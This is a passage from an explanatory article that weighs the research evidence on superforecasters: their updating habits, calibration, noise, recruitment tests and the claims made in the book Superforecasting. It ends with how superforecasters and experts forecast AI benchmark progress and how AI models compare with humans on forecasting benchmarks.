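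The best experimental evidence comes from training, which the researchers assigned at random. In Scientific American, they concluded from it that "belief-updating techniques can also be taught." Trained forecasters made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts and updated them 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of training's effect on accuracy, and more frequent ones for 17%.

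Those percentages warrant some caution because the training never told people to make small changes. Its lessons on past frequencies and on averaging should improve a first forecast and so leave less to correct later. Smaller updates would then be a by-product of the improvement rather than its cause.

### Calibration, discrimination and noise

Among ordinary forecasters, as among superforecasters, the best stood out more for discrimination (telling events that will happen from those that won't) than for calibration. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, discrimination on one set of questions correlated at −0.57 with error on another set, while miscalibration correlated at 0.36. Most people were fairly well calibrated, so there was less room to stand out on calibration.

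Forecasters who made small, frequent updates beat those who made large, infrequent ones by 0.140 on the Brier score. Better discrimination accounted for 0.119 of that, or 85%, and better calibration for the remaining 0.021.

The best forecasters may have been better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't because they knew more, or because their judgments were less erratic. Satopää and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in someone's forecasts that is related to what actually happens, and noise is the part that is not. For example, a forecaster who says 40% on Monday and 60% on Thursday, with no news in between, is adding noise.

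Superforecasters owed more of their advantage to reducing noise than to reducing bias or extracting more information, according to one statistical model. This fits the other findings reasonably well, since habits such as looking up past frequencies and averaging several estimates should make forecasts steadier. But how much of the advantage is credited to each source depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody can directly observe which part of a forecast is noise.

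### Using tests to recruit forecasters

Behaviour predicts accuracy better than test scores do, but an organization recruiting forecasters has no behaviour to observe yet, so a short set of tests can help. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that two free tests, the Berlin Numeracy Test and the Cognitive Reflection Test, together had a correlation of −0.28 with error. Adding two commercial intelligence tests did not improve the prediction. In a small later study with only 11 forecasting questions, a test of whether people's probabilities are consistent with each other had a stronger correlation with error, −0.50.

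Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) developed a way to shorten the testing in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*. They gave a large set of tests to a sample of people to learn which tests best distinguish among weak forecasters and which best distinguish among strong ones. A computer can then estimate a new candidate's ability after each test and choose the next one accordingly, so that a strong candidate doesn't waste time on easy material. They tried the approach with 170 people and then with more than 1,000, and in the second group, scores from the selected tests were closely related to forecasting accuracy.

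Intelligence tests are most useful before people have started forecasting. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined their measures in a single model, intelligence scores added very little to predictions of accuracy once the model included how close people's first forecasts were to the crowd's and how they updated their forecasts. The scores added nothing once the model also included people's accuracy on past questions.

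## How well does the account in the book Superforecasting hold up?

Tetlock and Gardner based *Superforecasting* partly on data from the tournament and partly on interviews with its best forecasters. Kokotajlo reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found it hard to tell which of the book's recommendations came from the data and which from the interviews. The book's best-known claims need checking one at a time, because only some have published data behind them.

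### The portrait and the advice

The book describes the typical superforecaster as cautious, because nothing is certain, and humble, because the world is too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Superforecasters treat their beliefs as hypotheses to test. They enjoy puzzles, are comfortable with numbers, and change their minds when the facts change. They think they can get better at forecasting, and they keep working at it.

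One of them, Tim Minto, updated his forecasts hundreds of times. He knew Bayes' theorem, the formula for how much new evidence should change a probability, but never used it in the tournament. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says he probably couldn't write it down from memory. Tetlock and Gardner present him as typical in adjusting his estimates bit by bit, according to the strength of new evidence, without doing the calculation.

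The book ends with "ten commandments" for forecasters, plus an eleventh against following the others too strictly. The central advice is to split a hard question into easier ones, look up how often similar events have happened, and only then adjust for what is special about the case. Forecasters should then look for other people's views and for arguments against their own, and combine the results. Slate Star Codex gives the example of estimating the chance of a war between North and South Korea in the next ten years. About 50 years without a war suggest a chance of no more than 20% per decade, and North Korea's loss of foreign allies might lower that to 15%.

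The book's advice has better evidence behind it than its description of superforecasters, because the project randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course that taught much of that advice. The course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. This supports the advice as a whole, but not each commandment individually. When trained forecasters noted which of the course's principles they had used, only comparison with similar past events was significantly linked to better forecasts. Kokotajlo suspects that even this link may be misleading, since questions with an obvious comparison could be easier to forecast.

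The book's portrait of superforecasters is harder to test. Some of the traits it describes, such as open-mindedness, were only weakly related to accuracy among ordinary forecasters. Its term "nondeterministic" is also easy to misread, since it means only that superforecasters do not believe events are fated. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write that superforecasters tended to see everything as subject to deterministic laws of science, a view that also rules out fate.

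### Is "perpetual beta" three times as important as intelligence?

Tetlock and Gardner use "perpetual beta," a software term for a program that is continually revised, to mean a person's commitment to updating beliefs and improving themselves. They call it the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster, "roughly three times as powerful a predictor as its closest rival, intelligence." A review on the economics website Econlib (2015) treated this as the book's main result.

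Kokotajlo searched for the source of the claim and found neither data nor a definition of perpetual beta precise enough to measure it. The closest published figures are the correlations with accuracy in the January 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which were 0.49 for the number of forecasts per question and 0.23 for pattern reasoning. The first correlation is about twice the second, and 3.3 times the correlation for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Measured by share of variation in accuracy, the number of forecasts per question accounts for almost five times as much as pattern reasoning (24% and 5%). "Three times" is therefore plausible, but the figure depends on the choice of measure and method.

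None of these figures measures a commitment to self-improvement. The researchers counted how often people entered forecasts, which also depends on their free time. The main analysis also left out the superforecasters, so it cannot show why people reached the top 2%. The data do support the 2019 chapter's narrower claim that the frequency of updating was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy.

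### Do superforecasters use finer probabilities?

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. American intelligence agencies now recommend a seven-step scale, from "remote" to "almost certain". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested how much information such scales lose, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions in the tournament.

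They divided the probability scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. With seven equal bins, for example, every forecast from 86% to 100% becomes 93%. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average across the questions, with the median in brackets.

| Group | Seven equal bins | Seven official bins (2015) | Three equal bins |
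|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 5.9% (3.6%) |
| Trained teams | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 17.8% (11.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |

Superforecasters lost the most, so their finer distinctions did carry information. (The 2019 chapter prints 10.4% in place of 40.4%. This is probably a misprint, since Mellers, in *Returns to Precision*, a set of slides, gives the same 40.4% as the journal article.)

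But the 40.4% makes the loss look larger than it was. Superforecasters' scores were often so close to zero that a tiny change was a large percentage. If a superforecaster says 99% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.0002. Rounding the forecast to 93% raises the score to about 0.01, which is about 50 times worse but still excellent. The median of 10.2% better reflects the loss on a typical question.

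Precision also mattered far more at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Rounding to seven equal bins made superforecasters' scores 85.8% worse on average for forecasts below 14% or above 86%, but only 1.8% worse for forecasts near 50%. Rounding to the official scale lowered accuracy less because its bins are narrower at the ends. As Friedman and colleagues say, rounding cost superforecasters some accuracy in every part of the scale, but most of the benefit of precision came from distinctions like the one between 2% and 10%.

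Popular accounts disagree about how fine these distinctions were. Slate Star Codex says that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly when Tetlock rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points, "or 10, or whatever". Kokotajlo also gave 5 points at first, and concluded that superforecasters made use of all 101 whole percentages, but later added a note that the right figure might be 10. The right figure is 10. The May 2015 paper tested rounding in steps of 5, 10 and 33 points, and superforecasters' scores became significantly worse at 10, while other forecasters' scores became significantly worse only at 33. Rounding in steps of 5 may still have made superforecasters slightly less accurate, since a small loss is hard to detect.

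Friedman and colleagues reached a similar figure with another method. For each person, they looked for the smallest number of bins that did not make the scores significantly worse. The average for superforecasters was 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. The study's regression estimates between three and four bins for a typical man who was never a superforecaster. Some of this gap arises because superforecasters made many forecasts, which makes small losses in accuracy easier to detect.

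In a seminar published by Edge (2015), Tetlock illustrated fine-grained updating with Hillary Clinton's election chances moving from 60% to 58%, 57% and then 63%. Such small revisions may be sensible, but these tests cannot show that any single one was informative. Avoiding multiples of ten also does not seem to help by itself. People who did so did not gain more from precision than others with similar accuracy, and neither numeracy nor education made a difference.

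### Did they beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The claim that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secret information goes back to a Washington Post column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for such analysts. People usually cite a later study, in which Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on 139 questions, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014.

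This market operated on a classified network, where government employees traded points on the outcomes of events. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it in total. Goldstein's group found that the project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15, 34.7% better than the market's 0.23.

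The winning method was an algorithm that combined the latest forecasts from a selection of the project's members, both superforecasters and regular forecasters, and gave more weight to people with good records and test results. It then pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 100%, because each person knows only part of the relevant information and the average of their forecasts therefore tends to be too cautious. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's most successful rule raised the combined odds to a power. Squaring the odds, for instance, turns a combined forecast of 80% (4 to 1) into 94% (16 to 1).

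Goldstein's study therefore did not compare superforecasters with analysts, either individually or as groups. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, which continues the project's work, have confirmed this and admit that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. They add that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column could not have been based on the finished study.

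The research consultancy Arb raised a further objection in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review posted partly under usernames. The review points out that the project's own prediction market was only about as accurate as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of its forecasters' predictions was notably worse. Much of the 34.7% may therefore have come from the algorithm. Goldstein's group also picked the best method after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it. A fairer test would have applied the same algorithm to the analysts' forecasts.

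The indirect evidence is more favourable to superforecasters. They had their own prediction market in the project's fourth year, and Good Judgment found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and the algorithm. Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecaster teams beat prediction markets by 15 to 30%. If the project's ordinary market was about as good as the analysts' market, superforecaster teams would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. But this argument combines results from different years and questions, and it still compares teams with a market.

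It is also unclear how well the market represented analysts. Mandel (2019), in *Too Soon to Tell if the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate than Intelligence Reports*, notes that its users were a small, self-selected group who may have been better than average at giving numerical forecasts. But they could also bet on subjects outside their own field. One reader commented on the Arb review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble.

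The project's leaders helped spread the stronger version of the claim. In their 2017 paper, Mellers and colleagues cite Goldstein's study as showing that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by roughly 30%, and the 2019 chapter makes the same claim about "intelligent lay people". Tetlock was more careful in a seminar that Kokotajlo quotes, where he said the project had beaten a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25 or 30%.

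### Are they generalists?

Superforecasters came from fields as different as law, pharmacy, photography and venture capital. Mellers and colleagues call them "super-generalists" because the tournament covered too many subjects for anyone to be an expert in all of them. Their 2017 study, which included the medical scan problem described earlier, consisted of two online surveys. One had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the other had 67, 90 and 186 respectively.

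To measure consistency, the researchers asked what probability people would attach to phrases such as "likely" when the phrases described different events. The event influenced the answers of superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates about equally. But superforecasters gave narrower ranges for what a phrase could mean. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" was 20 percentage points wide on average, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates.

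The second survey also included five problems that require Bayes' theorem. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Respondents had to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. So about 103 women test positive, and 8 of them, or about 8%, have cancer.

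| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cookies drawn from two jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracks in engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Breast cancer test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Balls drawn from two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |

The table gives the share of each group who came within one percentage point of the right answer. Superforecasters did much better on all five problems, although most of them still got three wrong. Superforecasters who missed the answer were generally no closer to it than others who missed it. This suggests that superforecasters did better because more of them knew the rule, or thought to apply it, not because they had a better feel for probability. Some may have learned the rule from the project's training.

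The study is good evidence that superforecasters' reasoning skills extended beyond politics, but it did not compare them with specialists. Few studies have made that comparison. According to one review, the best of them showed forecasters and health professionals performing about equally well. An unpublished extension of another study gave forecasters an advantage of about 3%. Tetlock's earlier research offers little support for the idea that any clever amateur can match an expert, because the "dilettantes" who did as well as its specialists were experts in neighbouring fields.

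### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters have had difficulty predicting progress in artificial intelligence. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on long-term risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some questions asked how well AI systems would do on standard tests by the middle of 2025. In a 2025 follow-up report, the institute compared the forecasts with what happened. The percentages are the probabilities each group had given to the actual result.

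| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Four questions are a small sample, and these were related, so anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed them all. But the errors expose a weakness in the book's advice to start from how often similar things have happened. That works well for coups and elections but badly when a technology is improving much faster than it used to. People who followed the research closely had more reason to expect the faster improvement.

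AI systems now make forecasts too. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on the institute's ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of people and AI models, while the best model had 0.101. On the version of the scale used, always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute projected from the trend that the models would catch up around November 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a separate contest between AI systems and professional forecasters, a different group from the superforecasters, chosen for their records on its site. The professionals were still clearly ahead in spring 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to late 2026, when the models may well be level with the human forecasters or ahead of them.
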